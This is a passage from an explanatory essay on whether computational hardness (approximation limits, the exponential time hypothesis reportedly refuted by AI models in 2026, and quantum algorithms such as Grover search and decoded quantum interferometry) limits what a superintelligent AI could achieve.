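Max-Cut is a unique game with two colours in which every rule requires the two ends to differ. In 2004 Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing more than 0.878 of the maximum cut is NP-hard. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this to every constraint satisfaction problem, where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints as possible and each constraint involves a fixed number of variables. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in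 Bounded Degree Graphs* that a version of the Goemans–Williamson method is the best possible for all these problems if the conjecture holds.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an internal model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formalisation in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. The proof gives a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games. According to Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the model was working on a different question about approximation and needed the conjecture as a step. Gasarch writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that in January he had expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years.

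The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, called the paper impossible to read without AI help and its central construction "some alien craziness" (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). But she noted that the release contained direct proofs of the main applications. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's guide to the release, lists separate proofs for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover that don't rely on unique games. Vertex Cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of people that includes at least one person from every pair of friends.

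The table shows how the limits changed. All of these limits assume P ≠ NP. The figures for Max-3-Cut, which allows three groups instead of two, come from Ni's *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut* (2026).

| Problem | Best known guarantee | Published limit before October 2026 | Limit now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 of the largest cut | 0.941 | 0.878 |
| Max-3-Cut | 0.836 of the largest cut | 0.941 | 0.836 |
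| Vertex Cover | 2 times the smallest set | 1.41 times | 2 times |

In these cases, the guarantee can't be improved any further unless P = NP. But the theorem doesn't make P ≠ NP any more likely. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the released results brings the question closer to an answer.

The theorem also implies little about puzzles of practical size. In 2010 Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for unique games that takes less than exponential time. Xie explains that this is compatible with the theorem because the reduction raises the size of the original formula to an enormous power. When the permitted errors are small, even a short formula becomes a puzzle too large to write down. Much smaller hard puzzles may exist, but the theorem doesn't provide them.

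### Guarantees and ordinary results

If P ≠ NP, many problems are hard even to approximate well. No program on an ordinary computer, however intelligent the program or its designer, can efficiently guarantee more than 0.878 of the optimum for Max-Cut or beat random assignment by any fixed margin for 3-SAT. A superintelligence therefore could not always escape the intractability argument by settling for approximate answers. Walsh is right in this sense to expect that even a superhuman intelligence would be unable to solve some problems approximately. A defender of the argument can replace "exact planning is NP-hard" with "guaranteeing good plans is NP-hard", at least for planning tasks that contain one of these problems.

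But a guarantee has to cover the worst instance, so it can be far below what an algorithm usually achieves. In experiments on several kinds of random networks, Goemans and Williamson usually got within about 4% of the best cut. SAT solvers that exploit structure satisfy every clause of many industrial formulas, although efficient methods can guarantee at most seven eighths.

Sometimes there are guarantees that cover realistic instances. For tours between points on a flat map, Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found efficient algorithms in 1996 that get as close to the shortest tour as desired. Simple restrictions don't always help this much. If nobody in a network has more than d friends, Buhai and colleagues can guarantee slightly more than 0.878 for Max-Cut, but the gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d. They also show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, so a defender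 of the argument can fairly say that few connections alone don't make the problem easy.

### When a few per cent matter

Suppose the shortest route for a delivery van is 150 kilometres and a program finds one that is 2% longer. The extra three kilometres add about five minutes of driving and less than a euro of fuel. Traffic changes the driving time by more than that from one day to the next, so the shortest route may not be the fastest. A company that spent days computing a proof that a route was the shortest would probably lose money. A machine that planned routes within 2% of the best, for thousands of vans at once, would be far better than any human dispatcher.

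Suppose a chip designer wants to know whether a new circuit always gives the same output as an old one. A SAT formula can describe both circuits, with clauses that make every gate work correctly and one final clause that requires the outputs to differ. Any setting that satisfies the whole formula gives an input on which the new circuit's output is wrong. If there are 100,000 clauses, the designer can pick any input, work out the value on every wire, and satisfy at least 99,999 of them. Satisfying 99.999% of the clauses therefore takes no searching, but it doesn't show whether the new circuit has a fault.

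Mathematical proofs are similar. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the papers OpenAI released in October, none of which had come with Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error.

A machine can fail on most tasks like these and still be useful. According to Fortnow, OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted. Yet its proofs included one that specialists had sought for 24 years. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

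## Growth rates and the problem sizes real machines meet

P versus NP is about inputs of unlimited size, so a polynomial-time algorithm can be useless in practice and an exponential one can work well. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a famous conjecture about how hard 3-SAT is. The algorithms they found don't help with any formula that could fit in a computer.

### Polynomial and exponential time at real sizes

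An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but on an input of size 2 it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. An algorithm that takes 1.1ⁿ steps is exponential, but at the same speed it finishes an input of size 300 in 44 minutes. The exponential algorithm is faster at every size from 2 to about 9,600, and at that upper size each algorithm needs a number of steps with about 400 digits.

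A large constant factor can also make a polynomial algorithm unusable. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour found a way to test whether a network contains a given pattern (in a certain technical sense of "contains") in a number of steps proportional to n³. The constant is so large that nobody could run the algorithm even for very small patterns.

The size of problem an exponential algorithm can handle depends heavily on the base. If the algorithm takes bⁿ steps, a thousand times more computing raises the largest n it can handle by log 1000 / log b. The table gives the largest n for one day of computing at a billion steps a second, ignoring smaller factors.

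| Steps | Largest n in a day | Added by 1,000 times more computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 10 |
| 1.618ⁿ | 66 | 14 |
| 1.3303ⁿ | 112 | 24 |
| 1.308ⁿ | 119 | 26 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 336 | 72 |

The first row is exhaustive search, and the next three are guaranteed running times for 3-SAT with n variables. According to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), Monien and Speckenmeyer published the 1.618ⁿ algorithm in 1985. The other two come from *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021). Better algorithms raised the limit from 46 variables to 119, and exhaustive search would need a machine about 10²² times faster to reach 119. The weak form of the intractability argument correctly assumes that faster hardware adds little to exhaustive search, but it leaves out the gains from better algorithms, which are possible even though those algorithms still take exponential time.

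Exponential growth becomes a problem at ordinary sizes. At 1.308ⁿ, the guarantee for a formula with 1,000 variables is more than 10¹¹⁶ steps. But that guarantee is for a known algorithm and doesn't follow from P ≠ NP. Suppose someone found an algorithm for 3-SAT that took n^(log log log n) steps, with logarithms to base 2. This isn't polynomial, because the exponent eventually passes every fixed number, but it only reaches 3 when n is 2²⁵⁶, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. So P ≠ NP could be true even if 3-SAT were easy for every formula anyone will ever write.

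Edmonds, who proposed polynomial time as the meaning of "efficient", has insisted that what matters is how quickly we can solve problems in the real world. *NP-complete Problems and Physics* describes how he interrupted a lecture to say this, and added that in practice P ≠ NP is "true today but might become false in the future".

### The exponential time hypothesis

P ≠ NP doesn't determine how long NP-hard problems take, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *Do NP-Hard Problems Require Exponential Time?* points out. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a more specific assumption, the *exponential time hypothesis*, or ETH. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

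All the algorithms in the table are compatible with ETH. The 1.308ⁿ algorithm takes 2^(0.387n) steps. If ETH is true, researchers may still be able to lower the 0.387, but they can't bring it as close to zero as they like. ETH implies P ≠ NP, but ETH could be false even if P ≠ NP. Gasarch called ETH "widely believed" in a draft from about 2024, which was already out of date when he published it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026).

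OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved ETH. A day later Anthropic published a separate disproof by a Claude model, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies also released Lean proofs. Each algorithm even counts the solutions of a formula. Apart from a polynomial factor, the number of steps is at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

where C is a constant. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below 1% of n, or any other fixed fraction.

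The fraction shrinks very slowly, though. If we ignore the log log n factor, n must be raised to the fourth power to halve the fraction. The bound is also far from polynomial. With C set to 1 and base-2 logarithms, it is about 2^967,000 steps for a formula with a million variables, while an n^3 algorithm would take about 2^60.

### The idea of the proof

Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs that ETH is false, though with weaker bounds. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a formula small enough to check by hand.

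Counting a formula's solutions is much easier when the formula splits into parts that share no variables. If 100 variables form two separate groups of 50, we can count the solutions for each group and multiply the counts, which means trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ settings instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the method changes the formula until it does, then works back to the original.

The example is (a or b) and (b or c). It has five solutions: four with b true, and one with b false and the other two true. The clauses share b, so the formula doesn't split into independent parts.

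We write 1 for true and 0 for false, and give a clause "x or y" the score 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The score is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the formula also works for values of x and y between 0 and 1. To count the solutions, we multiply the two clauses' scores for each of the eight settings and add up the results.

We replace b in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T) × b + T × c. When T is 0, the formula is unchanged. When T is 1, the second clause is "c or c", so the formula splits into one part with three solutions and another with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. For other values of T the total doesn't count anything, but it always equals 5 − 2T. So if we know that the total is a straight line with a slope of −2 and a value of 3 at T = 1, we can follow it back to T = 0 and get 5 without counting the solutions of the formula that doesn't split.

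In a large formula, no value of T cuts every link, so the algorithm lets the groups share a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and tries every combination of their values. The total is also a polynomial of high degree instead of a straight line. To reconstruct it, the algorithm needs many rates of change at several values of T, and these take a lot of computation because the formula splits only at exactly those values. Most of the proof is about keeping the total computation for all these steps well below 2ⁿ.

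OpenAI's paper obtains the bound above with its other method, which turns the formula into a network of small tables and combines them step by step. Anthropic's algorithm also works on a network of tables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) reports that each round of the algorithm's construction squares the number of tables but lowers the work per bit only by a constant factor. This is why the savings appear only at enormous sizes.

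### What fell with the hypothesis

The algorithms also disprove the *strong exponential time hypothesis*, or SETH, which said that for any constant c below 1, even 0.999, no algorithm can guarantee to finish within 2^(cn) steps if the clauses are long enough. Theorists had used ETH to derive hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds on the running times of other problems, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). For example, if ETH were true, trying every group of k people would be essentially the best way to find k mutual friends in a network of n people. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that such conclusions may still be true even though ETH is false.

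Some problems now have faster algorithms, at least in theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover among them. Another is Cluster Editing, which asks whether adding or removing at most k friendships in a network can turn it into separate groups of mutual friends. ETH had ruled out an algorithm for it that takes less than exponential time in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives one, though it needed a new translation to 3-SAT.

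The new bound doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating the problem to 3-SAT creates too many variables. Just writing down the order of n cities takes about n log n bits. With n log n variables, the exponent in the new bound is larger than n, so this approach is slower than an existing algorithm that takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Fortnow adds that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a far better 3-SAT algorithm than this one.

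SETH had also explained why nobody could find a much faster way to compute edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. The standard method takes about n² steps, and a method with a substantially smaller exponent would have disproved SETH. SETH can no longer explain the lack of a faster method, but the n² method remains standard. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) tries to re-establish the barrier using formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows, which the new algorithms don't cover.

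Most of the lower bounds based on ETH need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues replace ETH with a weaker hypothesis that Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. The weaker hypothesis implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any constant c below 1, and the new algorithms don't contradict it. For finding the shortest tour of n points on a flat map, ETH implied that the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to √n, or n^0.5. The weaker hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

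The replacement for the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) could also fail. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) reports that theorists disagree about whether the replacement is reasonable. ETH had seemed safe too before it was refuted, and two other standard hardness conjectures were refuted in the same month.

### The sizes at which the new algorithms would help

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien published *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, which calculates how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm stops trying every possible setting. He found that the version with the best bound is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81. The other version is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰)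 variables.

The threshold comes from a parameter in the proof. Roughly speaking, the algorithm takes the number of binary digits in the size of the input, divides it by 131,072 and rounds down. If the result is zero, the algorithm tries every possibility instead.

Even with a better choice of parameters, the bound is weak at realistic sizes. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then for 16 variables, log n is 4 and log log n is 2, so the exponent is 16 × 2 / √4 = 16, the same as for exhaustive search. The table continues the calculation.

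| Number of variables n | log n | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 100% |
| 256 | 8 | 106% |
| 65,536 | 16 | 100% |
| about a million | 20 | 97% |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 256 | 50% |
| about 2²⁰⁵⁰⁰ | 20,500 | 10% |

For 16 to 65,536 variables, the new bound is no better than exhaustive search. Written as a power of 2, the running time of the 1.308ⁿ algorithm has an exponent of 39% of n at every size, and the new bound doesn't beat it until n is about 2⁵⁵⁰.

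A constant of 1 is also very optimistic. Dias and Lima use natural logarithms, which make the exponent smaller for the same constant, but they still calculate that the bound beats exhaustive search only beyond about 10³² variables if C is 2, and 10³⁵¹⁷ if C is 10. They then work out the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. For these formulas, the proof guarantees no improvement over exhaustive search until the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

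A central hardness assumption turned out to be false, and SAT solvers still fail on the same formulas. Finding the proofs was an impressive achievement for the models, but the algorithms did not make them or any other machine better at planning, design or anything else.

The refutation of ETH is a problem for anyone who treats a theorem about growth rates as a limit on real machines. ETH was a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and someone could have based a stronger version of the intractability argument on it. That version would now have a false premise, but the practical difficulties would be as large as before. The refutation also doesn't support the view that hardness doesn't matter, because hard formulas of a few hundred variables are still hard to solve.

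### Impractical algorithms that led to practical ones

An algorithm too slow to use is sometimes followed by a much better one. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, the kind of problem that the travelling salesman method solves to get its lower bounds. In practice it was much slower than the simplex method from the 1940s, although simplex takes exponential time on some specially constructed inputs. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a different polynomial-time algorithm, and algorithms derived from it now compete with simplex in commercial software.

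The new 3-SAT algorithms have already improved a great deal. Majdoddin, working with Claude models, finished a paper on Anthropic's algorithm three days after it appeared. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the paper lowered the size at which the algorithm could overtake the best existing ones from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

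Majdoddin also found that no algorithm built on the same plan can gain anything on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, however good its constants are. A usable version would therefore need a new idea, as linear programming did. Fortnow doesn't expect the algorithm ever to beat CDCL, but he writes in Computational Complexity that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

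## Whether quantum computers would let AI solve NP-hard problems

P versus NP is about ordinary computers, so even a proof that P ≠ NP would leave open whether quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. *BQP* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. Repeating the computation and taking the majority answer can make the error probability arbitrarily small. If BQP contained the NP-complete problems, the intractability argument might not apply to an AI with quantum hardware, but most theorists expect that BQP contains none of them.

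### Why a quantum computer can't read off the right answer

The state of n quantum bits, or *qubits*, has a number called an *amplitude* for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n ordinary bits. A computer with enough qubits can give all 2¹⁰⁰ settings of a 100-variable formula the same amplitude, then check the formula on all of them in a single operation. This is the source of the popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once.

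Getting the answer out is difficult because measuring the qubits gives only one setting. The chance of getting each setting is the square of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are all equal, the result is a random setting, and tossing 100 coins would work just as well. In the header of his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), Aaronson warns that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying all solutions in parallel.

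Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative. If a computation can reach the same string in two ways, with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, the amplitudes cancel and the string never appears. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel, even though its designer doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong.

### Grover's search

Lov Grover found a general way to do this in 1996. Suppose a formula has three variables and exactly one of its eight settings satisfies it. Each setting starts with an amplitude of 1/√8, or about 0.354. The computer then repeats two steps:

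1. It checks the formula and flips the sign of the right setting's amplitude. This doesn't change any probabilities yet, because the squares stay the same.
2. It reflects every amplitude about the average, so that an amplitude below the average ends up equally far above it.

After the first sign flip, the average amplitude is 0.265. Reflecting every amplitude about this average lowers that of each wrong setting from 0.354 to 0.177 and raises that of the right one from −0.354 to 0.884.

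| Rounds | Amplitude of the right setting | Amplitude of each wrong setting | Chance of measuring the right setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33% |

The third round overshoots, so the computer has to stop at the right time. With N settings and one solution, the best number of rounds is about 0.785 × √N. With M solutions, that number is divided by √M, according to *Performance Gains in Quantum SAT Solvers Using ESOP Encoding* (2026).

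For a problem with 100 variables, Grover's method reduces a search from 2¹⁰⁰ steps to about 2⁵⁰. At a billion steps a second, the search would take days instead of 40 trillion years. But with 200 variables, Grover's method also needs about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A quadratic speed-up doubles the number of variables that a search can handle in a given time, but the time still grows exponentially.

For 3-SAT with n variables, plain Grover search takes about 1.414ⁿ steps, which is slower than the 1.308ⁿ that an ordinary computer can already guarantee. A quantum computer can reduce this to about 1.144ⁿ by applying Grover's idea to the random choices that the ordinary algorithm makes. At a billion steps a second on either machine, a day's computing would then be enough for 238 variables on the quantum computer and 119 on the ordinary one.

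### The limit on unstructured search

*Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved that a quantum algorithm that can only test candidate solutions cannot do substantially better than Grover's. A simplified version of the proof starts with a search through N empty places.

Each test spreads a total weight of 1 over the N places, where a place's weight is the square of its amplitude. After T tests the weights add up to T, so at least one place has received no more than T/N. Suppose we hide the solution there. A test that puts weight q on that place changes the computer's state by at most 2√q. The total change is greatest if the weight is spread evenly over the tests. Then q is at most 1/N each time, and the total change is at most 2T/√N. The computer can't reliably detect the solution until the total change reaches a fixed size, so T has to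 grow at least in proportion to √N.

The proof also requires that the steps between tests can't magnify the difference, which follows from the linearity of quantum mechanics. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson compares the amplitudes to parallel universes and explains that linearity prevents the universe with the right answer from sending it to all the others.

As Bennett and colleagues emphasize, the theorem doesn't prove that NP-complete problems lie outside BQP. It covers black-box search, but an algorithm for 3-SAT can read the formula's clauses. Ordinary algorithms use them to reduce the number of steps from 2ⁿ to 1.308ⁿ. The algorithms that refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) eventually beat Grover's 2^(n/2), although only on formulas too large to write down. A quantum algorithm might make still better use of the clauses.

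Nobody is likely to settle the question soon. BQP contains P, so a proof that NP-complete problems lie outside BQP would also prove P ≠ NP. *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) states that there is "little hope and no indication whatsoever" that these problems have enough structure for an efficient quantum algorithm. One argument for this view is now weaker because ETH has been refuted. Before the refutation, *A measurement-driven quantum algorithm for SAT* (2025) cited ETH as a reason to expect that even quantum computers need exponential time for SAT.

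### Why Shor's algorithm doesn't help

In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring whole numbers, which threatens much of today's encryption. No known algorithm for ordinary computers is nearly as fast. Shor's result does not imply that quantum computers could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Shor's algorithm works because factoring contains a repeating pattern, and nobody has found a comparable pattern in 3-SAT. To factor 15, we can divide successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four repeat. Because the pattern has length 4, we take 7 to half that power, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long to write out, but a quantum computer can find its length because the amplitudes for wrong lengths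 largely cancel.

Factoring is also probably not NP-hard. In its yes-or-no form, the problem is to decide whether a number has a factor other than 1 below some limit. The complete list of prime factors is short evidence for either answer. If factoring were NP-hard, every problem in NP would also have short evidence for a no answer. For example, there would be short evidence whenever a network contains no group of 300 mutual friends. Most theorists doubt that such evidence always exists.

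### Adiabatic computing and QAOA

Some quantum algorithms for optimization try to use the structure of a problem instead of only testing candidates. In 2001 Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed *adiabatic* computing, which turns a formula into a physical system whose energy is the number of broken clauses. A setting that satisfies the formula breaks no clauses, so it has the lowest energy. The computer starts with a simpler system in its lowest-energy state and gradually changes it into the formula's system. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its lowest-energy state and ends at a solution.

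The time needed for the change grows roughly as the inverse square of the smallest gap along the way between the lowest energy and the next one. If each added variable halved that gap, it would quadruple the time, so the time would grow faster than it does when trying every setting.

Farhi and colleagues simulated the adiabatic method on instances with up to 20 variables, and its running time seemed to grow only polynomially. Aaronson describes how Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Umesh Vazirani later constructed 3-SAT formulas on which the gap shrinks exponentially. These formulas have a false solution that satisfies most of the clauses and attracts the system, while very few states lead towards the true one. On other specially built formulas, the adiabatic method is exponentially faster than simulated annealing, an ordinary heuristic based on random changes, but other ordinary algorithms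 solve those formulas easily.

The *quantum approximate optimization algorithm* (QAOA) replaces the slow change with a limited number of alternating steps. One kind of step adjusts each solution's amplitude according to how good the solution is, and the other mixes the amplitudes of similar solutions. An ordinary computer usually tunes the steps to make good solutions more likely.

Quantum computers that run QAOA with error correction are still tiny. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran it on 12 error-corrected qubits made from 97 physical ones. Twelve yes-or-no variables have only 4,096 possible combinations, which a laptop can check almost instantly. The experiment advanced error correction, but it couldn't show that QAOA is faster than ordinary methods.

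### Decoded quantum interferometry

*Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2024) introduced the most promising recent proposal, *decoded quantum interferometry* (DQI). DQI gives larger amplitudes to solutions that satisfy more constraints, so a measurement tends to produce a good one. To prepare these amplitudes, the computer has to solve a different problem, correcting errors in a coded message. The more errors it can correct, the better the solutions it finds.

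DQI works best on a problem called optimal polynomial intersection. Each of many points has a set of allowed values, and the task is to find a polynomial of limited degree that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. The matching codes are Reed–Solomon codes, which engineers have known how to decode efficiently for decades.

DQI does better on this problem than any known efficient ordinary algorithm, but nobody has proved that ordinary algorithms can't match it. In *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry*, Kramer, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2026) proved that they can't for a version in which algorithms can only check whether a particular value is allowed. In one example, DQI satisfies about 86% of the constraints, while no efficient ordinary algorithm can reliably exceed 65% by any fixed margin. Like the limit on Grover's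 search, this result covers only algorithms that treat the problem as a black box.

Mazumder and Niroula (2026), in *Discovering New Problems for Decoded Quantum Interferometry*, proved that DQI, under its standard guarantee, can beat a simple ordinary method by at most about 21 percentage points. The example from Kramer and colleagues comes very close to this maximum. For Max-Cut, the corresponding codes can correct very few errors. Mazumder and Niroula cite Ojas Parekh's result that ordinary algorithms can exactly solve every Max-Cut instance on which DQI gives a useful guarantee. *Spin Glass Transitions Obstruct Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2025) describes a further obstacle on random problems.

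Proofs that approximation is NP-hard also apply to quantum computers, unless BQP contains NP. So although DQI can be very good at particular families of problems, it probably can't give strong guarantees for all of them. Mazumder and Niroula used AI agents to look for more suitable families and found two candidates, one based on cryptographic keys and the other on number theory, but neither is much like planning deliveries or designing an engine.

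### The cost of error correction

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one more reliable *logical qubit*. This makes every operation much slower. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one basic logical operation would take about 170 microseconds on a quantum computer, compared with a third of a nanosecond on an ordinary processor.

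Suppose that testing a candidate takes 100 such operations, or 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on the ordinary one. If the quantum computer needs M tests and the ordinary one needs M², the quantum computer is faster only when M is above about 515,000, which takes it 2.4 hours. Against 3,000 ordinary processors working in parallel, it needs about a year to catch up. In a more realistic example with 512 variables, Babbush and colleagues found that it would need 320 days to catch up with a single processor core.

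Grover's search would take roughly half a million years to search the settings of 100 variables at 17 milliseconds per test. The ordinary 1.308ⁿ algorithm needs about 5 × 10¹¹ steps for 100 variables, which would take less than ten minutes at a billion steps per second.

If the speed-up were larger, so that the ordinary computer needed M⁴ tests instead of M², the quantum computer would overtake 3,000 processors after about 20 seconds. According to Aaronson, one of the proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 shows that speed-ups of nearly this size exist for some problems in which an algorithm can only query its input. For unstructured search, however, the speed-up can't be more than quadratic.

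Hardware has improved since 2020. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports a failure rate of 0.0005% on Quantinuum's Helios processor. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a calculation on 70 logical qubits that would have taken ordinary data centers years. DQI would need a much larger machine. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025) estimates that a useful demonstration would take about six hours on 1,885 logical qubits, made from 800,000 physical ones. The same problem would take an ordinary computer more than 10²³ trials.

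Better error correction could make Grover's search worthwhile sooner. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) shows that most of the search's advantage can survive some kinds of noise, which earlier results had seemed to rule out. But Google's researchers still thought in late 2025 that a practical advantage within two decades would probably require more than the quadratic speed-up Grover's search provides. Babbush, King and colleagues (2025) add in *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* that no quantum computer had yet shown a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence. Quantum computers are most promising for simulating molecules and materials and for breaking codes. An AI could gain a lot from these uses without being able to solve NP-hard problems.

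### Hardness as a principle of physics

People have hoped that physical devices other than quantum computers would solve NP-complete problems. One old idea is to put pegs between two glass plates and dip them in soapy water, so that the soap film forms the shortest network connecting the pegs. Finding that network is NP-hard in general. When Aaronson tried the experiment, the film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but often failed to with more. A film can settle into a shape that no small change would improve, just as a rock can get stuck in a mountain crevice without reaching the valley.

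A person who left a computer running on Earth and traveled at nearly the speed of light would give the computer much more time to work than the traveler experienced, but gaining exponentially more time requires exponentially more energy. A computer that stored numbers with unlimited precision could also solve NP-complete problems quickly, but physicists think that a finite region can hold only a finite amount of information.

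Time travel, if it were possible, would let a computer solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Suppose a machine receives from the future a setting of a formula's variables. If the setting satisfies the formula, the machine sends it back in time unchanged. If not, it sends back the next setting in a list of all possible settings. The setting it sends must match the one it received, so if the formula has a solution, the machine can only receive a solution.

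Aaronson proposes that the intractability of NP-complete problems might eventually become a principle of physics, like the impossibility of perpetual motion. Physicists could then reject theories that would make these problems easy, including any that allow time loops, storage with unlimited precision, or nonlinear corrections to quantum mechanics. A nonlinear correction could magnify the tiny difference between a formula with one solution and a formula with none.

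Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas (2026) apply this principle to gravity in *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems*. They show that if gravity is classical and interacts with quantum matter in the standard way, a heavy qubit behaves nonlinearly and could in principle solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. They take this as evidence that gravity is quantum. Noise may weaken the argument. Aaronson pointed out that an earlier nonlinear scheme might magnify small errors along with the answer, and so fail in practice.

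Aaronson also gives a version of the principle that doesn't depend on growth rates. In this version, no physical procedure can decide, for every network of 100 million people, whether it contains 10 million people who are all friends with one another, even given 10⁸⁰ seconds and allowed a one-third chance of error. The refutation of ETH doesn't affect this claim, because the new algorithms don't help at that size.

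The principle is still much less secure than the ban on perpetual motion, since a mathematical proof that P = NP could overturn it. One can also question the choice of NP-complete problems. If physicists had instead treated the hardness of factoring as a law of nature, they would have wrongly concluded that quantum computers are impossible. Aaronson answers that solving NP-complete problems quickly would be a far greater power than factoring. That makes the principle more plausible, but it isn't independent evidence that it holds.

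### Physical limits and exceeding humans

Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argue from physical limits that quantum computers won't lead to superintelligence. They start from the idea that superintelligence depends on growing computing power. A finite space can hold only a limited amount of information, and measuring a quantum state reveals only a little of the information that describes it. From these limits, they conclude that quantum computers can't perform *hypercomputation*, solving problems that no ordinary computer can solve however long it runs.

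That conclusion is right, because everything in BQP is also in PSPACE, so an ordinary computer can solve the same problems if it has enough time. But people can't perform hypercomputation either, so a machine doesn't need that ability to be much better than they are. In their final conclusion, Grabowska and Gunia say more cautiously that if superintelligence comes, it won't come solely through quantum technologies.

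A limit on all hardware would keep machines close to human ability only if brains were already close to that limit. Brains are far below the limit on storage. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a maximum for the information that an object of a given size and energy can hold. For a brain-sized sphere weighing 1.5 kilograms, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. A human brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Even if each synapse stored 100 bits, together they would hold less than 1/10²⁵ of the maximum.

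The practical limits set by heat and the cost of electricity are far above what a brain uses, even though, as a defender of the argument can fairly point out, they will stop progress long before engineers get near Bekenstein's limit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data center uses 50 million times as much. Current chips may need far more energy than a brain to do the same work, but that is due to current engineering and doesn't follow from P ≠ NP or from the limits of quantum computers.

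## Whether a small advantage would be enough

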